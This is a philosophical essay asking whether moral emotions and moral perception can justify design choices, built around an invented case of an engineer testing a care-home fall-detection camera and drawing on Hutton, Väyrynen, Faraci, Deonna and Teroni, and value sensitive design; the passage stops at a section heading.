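# Can moral emotions and moral perception justify how technologies are designed?

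## What is a moral experience, and what would it mean for one to justify a design choice?

Moral epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies how people can know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong. The ethics of technology design studies how moral values should shape products while engineers can still change them. Both are relevant when a user, a nurse or an engineer feels that something is wrong with a device before having any argument about it, and the design team has to decide how much weight to give that feeling.

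In an invented case, a care home is testing a camera that detects falls in residents' bedrooms and alerts a nurse. An engineer watches a monitor to check whether the software can tell a fall from a person bending over. He sees an elderly resident changing her clothes. She looks up at the lens, pulls a towel to her chin and turns to face the wall. The engineer knows that she signed the consent form and that the camera could spare her a night on the floor with a broken hip. But he feels ashamed of watching, then indignant on her behalf, and he finds himself believing that the filming degrades her.

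### Moral experience, moral perception, moral emotion

The engineer may have inferred this belief from a principle such as "nobody should film people undressing" and the fact that the resident was undressing. Moral rationalists hold that all moral knowledge derives from principles that reason can discover, so experience supplies only the non-moral facts. Moral empiricists hold that some moral knowledge comes through experience of particular situations. Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, defines a moral experience as whatever mental state a person bases a moral belief on when the belief comes neither from inference nor from rational intuition (grasping a truth by reason alone).

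Philosophers have not settled on that usage. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, collects several others. For Maurice Mandelbaum, in 1955, moral experience was roughly the felt demand to do something or refrain from it. Garrett Cullity appears to use the phrase for moral judgement itself, and Eric Wiland uses it for the kind of experience that makes someone a moral expert. McGrath distinguishes experience of an activity, the kind listed on a résumé, from what she calls impressions, which are states that present the world as being a certain way. Ten years of work in care homes would be résumé experience. The engineer at the monitor had an impression, which is the kind of experience that could directly justify a belief.

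McGrath also objects to Hutton's definition, because what a belief is about does not settle how someone came to be justified in holding it. Someone can learn that a pretzel is salty by looking at it, which is not a taste experience. Likewise, a colleague could text the engineer that the filming is degrading. If testimony can justify a belief without inference, which McGrath admits is a controversial assumption, Hutton's definition counts reading the text message as a moral experience. McGrath proposes instead that moral experience is the privileged way of encountering moral properties, roughly as tasting is for saltiness, and that it involves feeling the pull or repulsion of what matters. Her objection to the wording seems right, but we can easily restrict the term to perceptions and emotions, which excludes reading the text message and keeps Hutton's idea of a state that a belief rests on.

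A moral perception is a perceptual experience that presents something as having a moral property. If the engineer had one, the filming looked degrading to him, much as a row of marks looks like a word to someone who can read. A moral emotion, such as guilt, indignation or compassion, presents its object as morally good or bad. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, gives the standard account of how emotions are structured and assessed. An emotion has a target, here the filming, and rests on information about it, here what the engineer saw on the monitor and knew about the trial. The emotion is fitting if the target really has the property the emotion presents it as having, so indignation at the filming is fitting only if the filming is wrong. It is justified if it is an appropriate response to the information the person has. Suppose filming a real resident like this would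 be wrong, but the woman on the screen was an actress the software company had hired for the test. If the engineer didn't know this, his indignation would be justified but not fitting.

Philosophers dispute whether moral experiences are perceptions, emotions or some mixture, but the camera case can be described either way.

### What a moral experience is not

Preferences are probably the easiest thing to mistake for moral experiences. ARIIA's *technology privacy and safety* (2023), a research summary from an Australian aged-care body, reports that some older people accept surveillance technology if it lets them keep living at home, and that they consider a monitored home more private than a long-term care facility. It also reports that people saw video cameras as violating privacy, because a stranger could be watching. The same person may prefer a camera to every alternative on offer and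 still experience the filming as degrading. Someone else may want the camera gone only because its light keeps her awake, which is a preference without any moral experience.

User satisfaction is even further from moral experience, since it measures how well a product meets people's wants. In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 how comfortable they were with various household activities. Each participant then spent time being monitored by a camera, a stationary robot or a mobile robot, and answered again as if that device were in their home. Average comfort fell for showering and, most of all, for sex with a partner, but it rose a little for exercising and for having an argument. Four of the six people in the camera group had also done something to protect their privacy, compared with two of the twelve who had a robot.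 The groups were very small, and the researchers had told participants to plan a surprise party for the person monitoring them, so the task gave people something to hide. Even a large study without this problem would measure comfort and behaviour, which don't show whether people think the monitoring is fair. Someone may cover up despite thinking it fair, or feel at ease because they no longer expect privacy.

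Unlike an emotion, a mood has no particular target. After a sleepless night, the engineer may find everything about the care home depressing, but that mood is not a response to the filming. He could also be in an excellent mood until the resident reaches for the towel.

Emotional empathy, in the sense Hutton borrows from psychology, is an emotional response that matches another person's. The engineer would have it if he blushed along with the resident. But he could also blush along with a resident who has spilled soup over a visitor, without seeing any moral wrong. Conversely, if the woman on the screen had advanced dementia and undressed in front of the camera without embarrassment, he would have no embarrassment to share, but he might well be more indignant than before.

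Moral sensitivity is a readiness to notice morally relevant features of a situation. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner argue that human attention tends to work this way, and they call the tendency "attentional moral perception". *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) replies to them. The name is a little misleading, because someone could notice the towel and the glance at the lens without seeing anything as wrong, as a tabloid photographer might. An engineer who misses most such features could still be struck by this case.

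A year before the trial, the engineer might have read an abstract principle, such as "it is acceptable to film someone undressing if she has agreed to it", and found it obviously true without picturing anyone. McGrath points out that much of what philosophers call judgements about cases is general in the same way, since it concerns any case that fits a description. The engineer's new belief, by contrast, is about this woman on this afternoon. It also conflicts with the principle he found obvious, so it can hardly have come from that principle.

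That leaves considered judgements, the conclusions people hold after reflection. Hutton describes a teacher, Mr Jaded, who can always tell when a pupil is being rude but cannot say what rudeness consists in and no longer reports feeling anything about it. A head nurse with twenty years' experience might say "you can't film that" and likewise report no feeling. She may have faint emotions that she doesn't notice. Or she may be inferring by analogy with earlier cases that did upset her, in which case she has a moral judgement without a moral experience. Conversely, the engineer might conclude after a week's thought that the camera is justified and still feel ashamed every time he sits down at the monitor.

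### Provisional justification and defeaters

Suppose that the engineer has a moral experience and believes what it presents. Those who think such experiences can justify beliefs generally mean that the justification is provisional, or "prima facie". The belief is justified unless something, called a defeater, removes or weakens the justification. *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who adds a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" to their coffee and then tastes salt. They were justified in believing that the bowl held sugar until they took the first sip.

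The textbook chapter *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief* gives the usual names for two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the grounds for it. Moretti and Piazza use the example of a wall that looks red. If the painter says that the wall is white, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the wall is not red. If a red light turns out to be shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer much of a reason to think so.

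Both could happen to the engineer. He might learn that the resident reached for the towel because the window was open, and that she had campaigned for the cameras and finds the whole thing funny. That rebuts his belief, at least partly. Or he might realise that he has been angry with the care home's manager since breakfast and would have disliked anything she approved. This undercuts the belief, because his indignation is now poor evidence of whether the filming is degrading. A defeater can itself be defeated. If he remembers that he approved three of the manager's other devices that same morning without any unease, his anger at her explains less of his indignation than he feared.

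The engineer in these examples learns of the defeater, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* also covers defeaters that a person is unaware of. Suppose most of the clips in the test set show actors, this one does not, and the engineer knows neither fact. His belief that the filming degrades her may be true and justified, but on some accounts it is not knowledge, because learning that most of the clips show actors would have destroyed his justification. If every unknown fact of this kind counted, hardly anyone would know anything, so one suggestion is to count only the evidence that a person ought to have had. This condition matters in design work, because an engineer whose decision will affect forty bedrooms cannot easily plead ignorance of something he would have learned by talking to the resident.

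### Prompting an inquiry and supporting its conclusion

An experience can also be useful without justifying anything. Suppose the engineer checks the system logs because he feels ashamed, and discovers that a contractor's night staff can watch the live picture. He concludes that the filming is wrong because strangers can watch residents undress without the residents knowing. His shame led him to check, but the logs and a principle about consent justify his conclusion. A colleague who felt nothing could reach the same conclusion by reading the same logs.

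Now suppose he learns nothing new from the logs, because every relevant fact was already in the risk assessment he wrote. If he still justifiably believes that the filming degrades her, the experience must be supporting that belief. A rough test is to remove the feeling from the evidence once the inquiry is over and ask whether the conclusion is less well supported.

The difference matters to Hutton's case for moral empiricism. On a rival view, emotions only draw attention to non-moral facts, and the moral belief rests on those facts. He replies that this view cannot explain how an experience could change the mind of someone who had already considered all the relevant facts. This reply works only if the person really had considered them all. When the engineer wrote "Residents undress in their rooms" in a risk assessment, he did not know how a particular woman turns to the wall, which is arguably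 further information. Real cases will often be hard to classify for this reason.

Some positions fall in between. Hutton mentions Catherine Elgin's suggestion that emotions provide starting points which carry some weight and which later reflection can revise. *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* (2018) argues that moral intuitions are not enough for judging new technologies but are necessary for finding out which values a responsible design should serve. The distinction matters in practice because a feeling that is supposed to support the conclusion needs some reason to be trusted, while one that only prompts an investigation can be wrong quite often and still be worth heeding, since checking the logs after a false alarm takes only an afternoon.

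### Why the design is open to moral judgement

According to Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024), most ethical work on design assumes that the moral effects of a technology depend on how people designed it as well as on how others use it. This contradicts a reply one might make to the engineer, that cameras are neither good nor bad and any wrong lies in what people do with them. On one account Van de Poel cites, a design embeds a value if people realise that value by using the product as its makers planned. On another, it does so if the product makes possible actions that help to realise the value. Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta present a monitoring system for older adults that can show the original picture, blur it, pixelate it, replace the person with an avatar or remove the person. Depending on the mode, a nurse who follows the instructions exactly may see a naked woman or a stand-in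 figure.

Design for values is van de Poel's umbrella term for methods that address moral values systematically, and from the start, in the design of products and services. The oldest of these methods is value sensitive design, which began with the computer scientist Batya Friedman. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. For the camera, that would involve asking what dignity or privacy means in a bedroom, finding out how residents and staff respond to the camera, and working out which features expose people and which protect them.

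Designers who work this way consider both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but don't use it. The nurse who gets the alerts is a direct stakeholder, and a visiting daughter who appears in the picture is an indirect one. The resident fits neither description comfortably, because the system exists for her but she never operates it. The method's website, *About VSD*, also distinguishes designers' values from stakeholders' values and from the values the technology explicitly supports. Under that distinction, the engineer's indignation is initially evidence of the engineer's own values.

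The values that designers consult also change over time. If bedroom cameras become ordinary, for example, a later engineer may watch the same scene and feel nothing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technologies for managing emergencies, draws on research into how technologies alter the moral expectations people bring to them.

Critics of value sensitive design have raised a problem very similar to the engineer's. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) relays Manders-Huits's charge that asking stakeholders for their values cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Van de Poel accepts the distinction, noting that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, which does not make discrimination morally valuable. He therefore wants stakeholders' stated values to be scrutinized, possibly through collective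 deliberation, to determine which values there are reasons to pursue. He does not want designers or their clients to decide this by themselves. The engineer can offer his moral experience as a reason in such deliberation if moral experiences can justify moral beliefs, but he will need a different reason if they can only prompt inquiry.

### From experience to judgement, and from judgement to design

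To justify a design choice, the engineer's experience must first justify the moral judgement that filming this resident in this way degrades her. That judgement must then give the team sufficient reason to make a particular change to the product. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. If the resident was only cold, the judgement may be mistaken, but blurring the picture could still be a good idea, say because the law requires it.

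Even if the judgement stands, it does not settle the design. It concerns one woman on one afternoon, while the design will apply in every bedroom, including those of people who would gladly give up some modesty for quicker help. If staff could have paused the test while she dressed, the wrong may lie more in the routine than in the device. A camera also cannot detect falls while it is off. Designers have procedures for turning a value such as dignity into norms and then into design requirements, but a value seldom determines a single product. The engineer's objection might be met by showing an avatar in place of the picture or by using a pressure mat beside the bed with no camera, and his indignation gives no reason to prefer either.

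## Can people literally see that something is wrong?

The engineer might explain his objection to the camera by saying he could simply see that the filming was degrading, but people use "see" loosely. Someone whose eyes are shut can still see that an argument is invalid. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, mentions the physicist who "sees" a proton when she is looking only at a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber.

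The literal claim is that a visual experience can present wrongness as well as the whiteness of a towel. People are normally entitled to believe what they see unless they have a reason not to. So if the claim is true, the engineer's moral belief may need no more support than his belief that the towel is white. This would depart from the traditional view. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, observes that most major writers in ethics have thought that moral knowledge depends largely on perceptual knowledge but is a different kind of knowledge.

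### From rowan trees to cruelty

Nearly everyone agrees that people see colours, shapes and movement. Susanna Siegel, a philosopher of perception, argues that they also see more complicated properties, such as being a rowan tree. The usual argument is that a rowan looks different to you once you have learned to recognise rowans, even though its colours and shapes haven't changed. The best explanation for this difference may be that being a rowan is now part of what you see.

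If so, perhaps people can also see that an act is cruel. In a well-known example from Gilbert Harman, you turn a corner and find some youths setting fire to a cat, and you don't need to work out that this is wrong. Audi thinks an onlooker who saw soldiers shooting peaceful protesters could see the injustice. As Väyrynen reads him, though, Audi claims only that we perceive wrongness by perceiving the facts that make an act wrong, and the wrongness need not be part of the visual experience.

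Toribio's *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) summarises the main objections to the claim that people can literally see wrongness. Perception is a causal process, but wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. Light reflects off the burning cat and the flames, but not off the wrongness of burning it. Wrong acts also have no typical look, unlike rowan trees. And a passer-by who watches the cat burn and sees nothing wrong with it needn't have poor eyesight. Justin McBrayer and Andrew Cullison have both defended moral perception against such objections. According to Toribio, most replies assume that perceiving something *as* anything requires background information. This seems to answer the objection about eyesight, since someone who sees perfectly well but knows nothing about trees may not see that a tree is a rowan. But it raises the question of where the moral background information comes from.

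Preston Werner offers a positive argument for moral perception, again by comparing two experiences. Two people watch the cat burning and both understand that it is in pain, but one of them lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Their experiences surely differ. Werner thinks the best explanation is that only the person who feels empathy perceives the burning as wrong.

Väyrynen replies that the same reasoning would imply that physicists visually experience protons. A trained physicist looking at the vapour trail immediately and confidently thinks "proton", while a beginner has to work it out. A simpler explanation is that training has made the step from trail to proton automatic. Likewise, someone brought up to abhor cruelty may move from seeing the burning cat to thinking the act wrong too quickly to notice a step, and feel revulsion as he does so. Väyrynen adds that people respond in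 much the same way to a photograph, a description or an imagined scene. A general ability to move from non-moral information to a moral response would explain all of these cases, while moral perception would explain only some.

He also looks at what people do when they doubt such an experience. Someone who doubts that two lines differ in length measures them. If the engineer doubted that the filming was degrading, he might lean closer to the monitor to check what the resident was doing. But once he was sure what she was doing, he would try to imagine the situation from her side or ask himself what he had overlooked, which is how people check a judgement. These points show that philosophers can explain their favourite examples without moral perception, but they don't prove that it never happens.

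### Cognitive penetration and the regress

The most widely discussed mechanism by which moral perception might happen is cognitive penetration, in which beliefs, emotions or other background states directly influence the content of perception. Hutton illustrates this with sine-wave speech. Researchers reduce a recording of a spoken sentence to a set of whistles, which sound like a meaningless jumble when you first hear them. If you listen to the original recording and then replay the whistles, you hear the sentence in them. The whistles now sound like words even though they haven't changed, so your perception of them is different, not just your beliefs about them.

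In cognitive penetration, the perceptual system uses the background state as it turns sensory information into an experience. A state that only makes someone look in a different direction doesn't count. If the engineer's dislike of the manager led him to watch the resident's face rather than her feet, he would see different things, but his dislike would not have penetrated his perception.

The obvious candidate for the background state is a moral belief. Hutton imagines Julia, who has come to believe through a faulty inference that homosexuality is wrong. When she sees two men kissing, her belief penetrates her visual experience, so the kiss looks wrong to her and she comes to believe that it is wrong. This new belief seems no better justified than the old one, since all the moral content of her experience came from the old one. Väyrynen calls this principle "garbage in, garbage out".

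If Julia's original belief had been justified, her perception might have passed that justification on, as memory does when you recall something you once had good reason to think. But the original belief would have needed its own justification. If it came from another perception of this kind, that perception must have depended on a still earlier justified belief, and so on. At some point, justified moral beliefs must have come from somewhere other than perception. Robert Cowan, David Faraci and Väyrynen all give versions of this regress objection. If it is right, moral perception could still exist and even be useful, but moral knowledge could not start there.

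The version in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (Faraci, 2015) does not depend on the details of cognitive penetration. Norm is driving with Vera when a bus cuts them off, and he sees that she is angry. He would still have seen anger if Vera had been acting, with the same scowl and shouting, so his perception of anger must rest on his experience of her behaviour. It can give him knowledge only if he knows, in some sense, that her scowls go with anger. Faraci then replaces the burning cat with an animatronic one and the fire with a hologram. A convinced onlooker would still see wrongness, so his moral perception must rest on his experience of the non-moral features. It can give him knowledge only with the help of what Faraci calls a moral bridge principle, which connects such features with wrongness. He argues that people cannot learn these principles by perception alone. The same argument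 applies to the engineer, who would have seen degradation on the monitor even if the woman had been an actress.

Werner and Faraci disagree about how much Norm has to know. In *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018), Werner argues that moral experiences can justify beliefs without prior substantive moral knowledge, and he accuses Faraci of over-intellectualising perception. Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, grants that Werner may well be right about that but stands by his own arguments. Infants offer support for Werner, since they presumably respond to scowls before they know any principle about them. But they may not yet know that anyone is angry, which favours Faraci.

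### Perception enriched by emotion

Hutton accepts the regress objection to perceptions that come from moral beliefs, and he adds that such beliefs cannot explain the most interesting cases. In his essay "A Hanging" (1931), George Orwell describes watching a condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows. Orwell writes that he saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of cutting a life short, and that he had never realised it "till that moment". If he had already believed that all such killing was wrong, he would have had nothing to realise, and if he had not, the belief could not have shaped what he saw.

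Hutton proposes instead that an emotion penetrated Orwell's visual experience. Orwell sees that he and his colleagues are about to kill a healthy man, and he feels a stab of guilt. The guilt makes the killing look wrong to him, and he comes to believe that it is wrong.

Leo Tolstoy's case is more dramatic because, as a young man, he believed in an ethics of progress on which executions were sometimes warranted for the sake of society's development. Then he watched one in Paris. He saw the heads come away from the bodies, heard them thump into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. On Hutton's account, horror and revulsion penetrated what Tolstoy saw and heard, so that he perceived the execution as forbidden despite his theory. Both men wrote after the event, and a good writer may say "I saw" because it reads better than "I felt". But the cases do show that an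 experience can go against a person's existing moral beliefs, which is hard to explain if those beliefs supplied its moral content.

According to Hutton, this kind of perception also avoids the regress. It can justify a belief only if the emotion behind it is justified, but a justified emotion requires only non-moral information and a fitting response to it. People learn to respond fittingly through upbringing and later experience, and Hutton sees no reason they would need justified moral beliefs first. On seeing the resident turn to the wall, the engineer could feel indignant without having accepted any principle about filming.

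But Väyrynen thinks that our moral beliefs help to shape our emotional habits. He would be revolted by the burning cat, for example, partly because he believes that gratuitous suffering is wrong. If the same is true of Tolstoy, his horror may have come partly from what he believed before he took up the ethics of progress. That alone wouldn't restart the regress, since a belief can help to cause a habit without justifying the resulting emotions. It does, however, make it harder to know when an experience is independent evidence. If the engineer feels indignant mainly because a privacy course taught him to, his indignation adds little support to what the course taught.

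The case of Katherine shows the limit that Hutton acknowledges. Unlike Julia, Katherine accepts no moral principle against homosexuality, but she tends to have negative emotions towards gay people. When she sees two men kissing, she feels outraged, the outrage penetrates her experience, and the kiss looks wrong to her. Her belief that it is wrong is unjustified because nothing she has seen makes a kiss wrong. Yet the kiss may look as plainly wrong to her as the hanging did to Orwell. So hearing how vividly the filming struck the engineer as degrading will do little to help a colleague decide whether to trust him.

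### Is it the perception or the emotion that matters?

Hutton's proposal requires emotions to change what people perceive. Psychologists have reported many effects of this general kind. In studies he cites, people made fearful by music tended to find the threatening animal in an ambiguous picture, and people who had just been socially rejected judged others to be physically closer. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, dispute all the research claiming that beliefs, desires and emotions directly affect what we see. Hutton reports their objection that the effects in the emotion studies may come from shifts of attention. For example, fear might make someone look first at the part of a drawing that resembles jaws, and that would be enough to determine which animal they see.

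Hutton replies that most cognitive scientists now accept cognitive penetration, but he treats penetration by emotion only as a promising hypothesis. That seems about right, and even a little generous for morality, because an experiment on whether another person looks closer doesn't tell us whether an act can look wrong. A year earlier, in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton wrote that nobody had found empirical evidence of perceptual experiences with moral content. His later argument is mainly about what would follow if such experiences exist.

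Cowan raises a different problem, the redundancy objection. Even if Orwell's guilt did change what he saw, the guilt may be what justifies his belief, in which case the perception adds nothing. Hutton replies that the case of Katherine shows only that the emotion must be *justified* for the perception to justify a belief, not that the emotion must itself be able to *justify* the belief.

He sketches a view on which Orwell's guilt alone would not justify his belief that the hanging is wrong, but a visual experience penetrated by that guilt could. On this view, a mental state can justify a belief about wrongness only if it represents something as wrong. Emotions don't do this, because guilt is a way of relating to what one has done rather than a representation of it as wrong. Once guilt has penetrated Orwell's visual experience, however, that experience represents the hanging as wrong and so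 can justify his belief.

So the perception need not be redundant, but whether it is depends on a disputed theory of emotions. Hutton doesn't rely on that theory in his article on moral experience, where he argues that moral experiences are emotions and admits that this is also the simpler account of Tolstoy. The dispute may not matter much to a design team. Whether the engineer's belief rests on his indignation or on a perception that the indignation has altered, his colleagues have to ask whether he was responding to something that really makes filming wrong.

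### Attention to morally relevant features

Perception could also contribute without presenting anything as wrong. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, propose that our perceptual attention tends to pick out what they call moral difference-makers, the features that make an act right or wrong in a given situation, such as someone's wincing in pain. In an example they borrow from Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. This puts Joan in a better position than John to offer her seat, even if she doesn't see any moral property.

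The evidence for sensitivity to morality is more direct than the evidence for moral content, though it varies in quality. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, and participants identified moral words such as "victim" more often than other words of similar length and frequency. Firestone and Scholl got the same kind of result with words about fashion and words about transport. Toribio agrees with them that memory is the likely explanation. Reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse", and the moral words in a list would make each other easier to recognise in the same way. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about sensitivity to morality.

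In another study, Anderson and colleagues paired neutral faces with gossip, such as that the person had thrown a chair at a classmate. They showed a different image to each eye, which makes people see the two images in alternation. Faces that participants had linked with bad behaviour stayed in view longer. Toribio attributes this to a general tendency to remember negative information. But in the summary that Vance and Werner quote, Anderson and colleagues report a stronger effect for bad behaviour than for negative information that wasn't about social behaviour. They did not separate immoral behaviour from other unpleasant behaviour, so Toribio may still be right that the effect isn't specifically moral.

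The studies of choices seem more useful. Teoh and colleagues asked people to accept or reject ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner. When participants had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at the partner's. In some trials the experimenters randomized which payoff participants saw first, and this also affected their generosity, so attention did not merely reflect how generous they already were. With ten seconds to decide, where they looked first made no difference.

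Hutton agrees that this kind of attention exists and that moral agents need it, but he argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that it cannot tell anyone what is wrong. Some of the relevant facts are not visible. To judge a remark that contains a coded racial insult, for example, a listener needs to know some social history. More fundamentally, someone who attends to every non-moral feature of a scene still needs a way to get from those features to a moral conclusion. The engineer can apply a suitable principle if he already accepts one, but attention does not explain how he knows that principle.

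Hutton also doubts that attention can explain Tolstoy's change of mind, since Tolstoy knew beforehand that guillotines cut off heads and that falling heads make a noise.

Hutton thinks that emotions often direct attention in the first place. An emotion keeps a person's attention on its object, and what they then notice can strengthen the emotion or dispel it. Someone who is starting to get angry at an insult may notice a wry smile and realise that it was a friendly joke. In the same way, an initial feeling of shame could make the engineer look more closely at the resident's face, and he might see that she is distressed or that she is laughing. Hutton's opponents Vance and Werner partly agree, since they also allow that moral judgements feed back into what people attend to. Attention can improve the information an emotion responds to, even if it cannot replace the emotion.

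### What designers learn to overlook

Toribio studies what drives attention by looking at cases where people fail to notice a wrong. She draws on Jessie Munton's idea of a salience structure, which is roughly the order in which information comes to someone's mind. In a prejudiced person, social categories such as race come to mind too readily. A native English speaker who sincerely believes in equality may compliment a colleague on her fluency without noticing that he is treating her as a foreigner. His values may be fine, but they don't help him if he never attends to the relevant facts.

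Professional training presumably produces salience structures too, though none of these experiments tested designers. An engineer who has spent months distinguishing falls from bends will see joint angles and the distance between a head and the floor. He may see the towel only as an object that hides the shoulders and causes software errors. This focus makes him good at his job, but if he feels nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A nurse who looks at faces all day might see the problem at once, but she might miss something obvious to him, such as the fact that the system is saving the pictures.

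Incentives can have a similar effect. Vance and Werner describe an experiment by Hochman and colleagues in which participants reported which side of a screen showed more dots. In some trials the experimenters paid for correct answers, and in others they paid for choosing a particular side, whether or not it was correct. When paid for choosing a side, participants looked less at the dots that would have shown them the right answer. A team whose bonus depends on detecting falls might spend little time looking at what else the camera shows, without anyone deciding to ignore it.

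Changing what designers look at before they judge is more promising, for example by having them watch a recording once for the falls and once for the resident's face. Simply having them look for more things to object to is not enough, because someone with Katherine's emotions would find plenty. The result with the ten-second limit gives some reason to hope that time alone will help, although choosing between two sums of money is much easier than reviewing a camera.

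Protecting the resident's privacy can also hide signs that something is wrong. If the software replaces her with an avatar, the engineer no longer sees her, but he also no longer sees the towel or her glance at the lens. He could then test the system for a year without seeing anything that might trouble him. Recordings of actors would restore some of those details, but an actress who has agreed to undress for the test may not think to turn to the wall.

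## Can an emotion justify a moral judgement?

An engineer who notices the towel and the resident's glance at the lens still needs a way to get from these details to the belief that the filming is wrong. An emotion might help by changing what he sees, but in his article on moral experience Hutton defends the simpler view that the emotion is the moral experience and that the belief can be based on it directly.

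### Fred watches *Roots*

Hutton's main example comes from Richard Werner (1983). Fred is a utilitarian, so he thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. He knows that his theory would permit slavery in some circumstances, and after careful thought he has accepted this. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America. He concludes that slavery is obviously wrong and that his version of utilitarianism must therefore be false.

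Fred can't have inferred this from his principles, because they implied the opposite. People sometimes give up a principle when they discover that it has an absurd consequence, but Fred already knew about this one. He had also checked slavery against a range of moral principles, so the series is unlikely to have reminded him of one he had missed. Nicholas Sturgeon suggests that Fred had unconsciously accepted anti-utilitarian principles all along. Hutton thinks it uncharitable to say this of everyone who changes their moral outlook, although it may well be true of some, who defend one theory in a seminar and live by another.

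Hutton then varies the case. Barney holds the same theory as Fred and watches the same series. He understands what the characters are going through, but he lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Hutton sees no reason to think that Barney would change his mind, and cites evidence that people with this deficit have trouble making moral judgements for themselves when they have no rule to apply. Wilma reads the novel on which the series was based. She is as horrified as Fred and changes her mind too, although she has seen only words on a page.

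Fred's moral experience comes with an emotion, disappears when Hutton removes the emotion from the example, and survives when he removes the perception. David McNaughton's example of Pius follows the same pattern. Pius condemns all sex outside marriage until he learns that the neighbours he has come to admire are not married. He would probably have gone on condemning it if he had found them merely pleasant, but he might still have changed his mind if he had made friends with them entirely by letter. Hutton concludes that moral experiences are emotions, because this is the simplest explanation of all these cases.

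A defender of moral perception could reply that Wilma sees the wrongness of slavery in her mind's eye. Hutton considers such an account, based on Jennifer Church's work, in which people imagine different ways to proceed from a situation and find out which ones their principles allow. But Wilma's principles allow slavery, so imagination guided by them would not have changed her mind.

The argument has some weaknesses. Hutton's observations are judgements about people he or other philosophers invented, and real people who lack emotional empathy presumably differ from Fred in other ways too. Even if Fred needed an emotion to change his mind, it doesn't follow that the emotion was his moral experience, since he also needed electricity, which was not a moral experience. Hutton's answer is that an emotion, unlike electricity, already presents slavery as wrong, so no further mental state is needed.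 That seems reasonable, unless we have independent evidence of a further state.

The bigger gap concerns justification. In a footnote, Hutton mentions a white supremacist who watches the same scenes with approval. He reasonably sets this viewer aside, since he is asking what happens when the emotion is missing, not when it is different. But to decide whether to trust Fred, we need to compare him with the supremacist, whose emotion presents slavery as good. Hutton shows which state Fred's belief rests on, but we need a separate account of when that state is good enough to support the belief.

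### When an emotion is itself justified

Deonna and Teroni (2025) point out in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* that we ask people to justify their emotions as well as their beliefs. They use the term "cognitive base" for the mental state that gives an emotion its object. The cognitive base of the engineer's indignation is what he sees on the monitor and knows about the trial. Whether his indignation is justified depends on this information, and philosophers disagree about what it has to include.

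If his indignation could be justified only after he had judged that the filming was wrong, it could never justify that judgement. At the other extreme, any reliable sign of wrongdoing might be enough to justify indignation. Suppose a red lamp in the corridor happened to light up only when someone was mistreating a resident. On this view, the engineer's indignation at the sight of the lamp would be justified even if he had no idea what the lamp meant. Most philosophers of emotion think this makes justification too easy.

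Deonna and Teroni have defended an intermediate position they call the simple view. A dog is dangerous because of its sharp teeth and erratic behaviour, and someone aware of these features can justifiably fear it without first thinking of it as dangerous. Likewise, the engineer's indignation is justified if he is aware of the ordinary facts that make the filming wrong, such as that a stranger is watching a woman undress and that she is trying to hide.

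But how do we know that he is responding to a wrong and not just to a towel? Deonna and Teroni suggest looking at how someone would react in other situations. Jane gets angry when a man steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had read her private emails, but not if he had stepped on her foot by accident or apologised at once. This pattern suggests that she is responding to offence and not to pressure on her toes. A design team could ask the engineer similar questions. If he would be just as indignant about a recording of the resident's phone calls, but not about footage of a paid actress, he is probably responding to the intrusion. If he would be equally indignant about a new thermometer, he is probably responding to the manager who ordered it. People don't always predict their own reactions well, so showing him the thermometer would be better than asking how he would react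 to it.

### How an emotion could stop the regress

Hutton answered the regress objection by arguing that a justified emotion needs no prior moral belief, and the simple view explains how this could be. The engineer is indignant because a woman is hiding from a camera that a stranger is watching, and he knows this by looking at the monitor.

Some philosophers object that an emotion can't justify a belief unless the information behind it already does. Hutton offers two replies. One is that some emotions, such as metaemotions (emotions about other emotions), may have no information behind them. Someone might hate his own jealousy without first forming a separate view of it. This reply is of little use to the engineer, whose indignation plainly rests on information. The other, from Robert Cowan, is that an emotion can depend on information and still add to it. The engineer's indignation supports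 nothing if he is wrong about what is on the monitor, but if he is right, it gives him new evidence about the moral significance of the facts.

Deonna and Teroni explain why facts alone might not be enough. A colleague who ignores you and a doctor who keeps you waiting for an hour may both be treating you offensively, but their behaviour has little else in common. Perhaps we can recognise both as offensive only because both make us angry. If so, someone who had never been angry could know all the facts about a new case and still not know whether it was offensive.

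They also see a problem with this. If awareness of the teeth and the erratic behaviour is enough to justify fear of the dog, it is hard to say why it isn't also enough to justify the judgement that the dog is dangerous. The fear would then add nothing to the justification. This may be the hardest question in the debate, and it is close to the one Michael Brady raises.

### Does the emotion only stand in for reasons?

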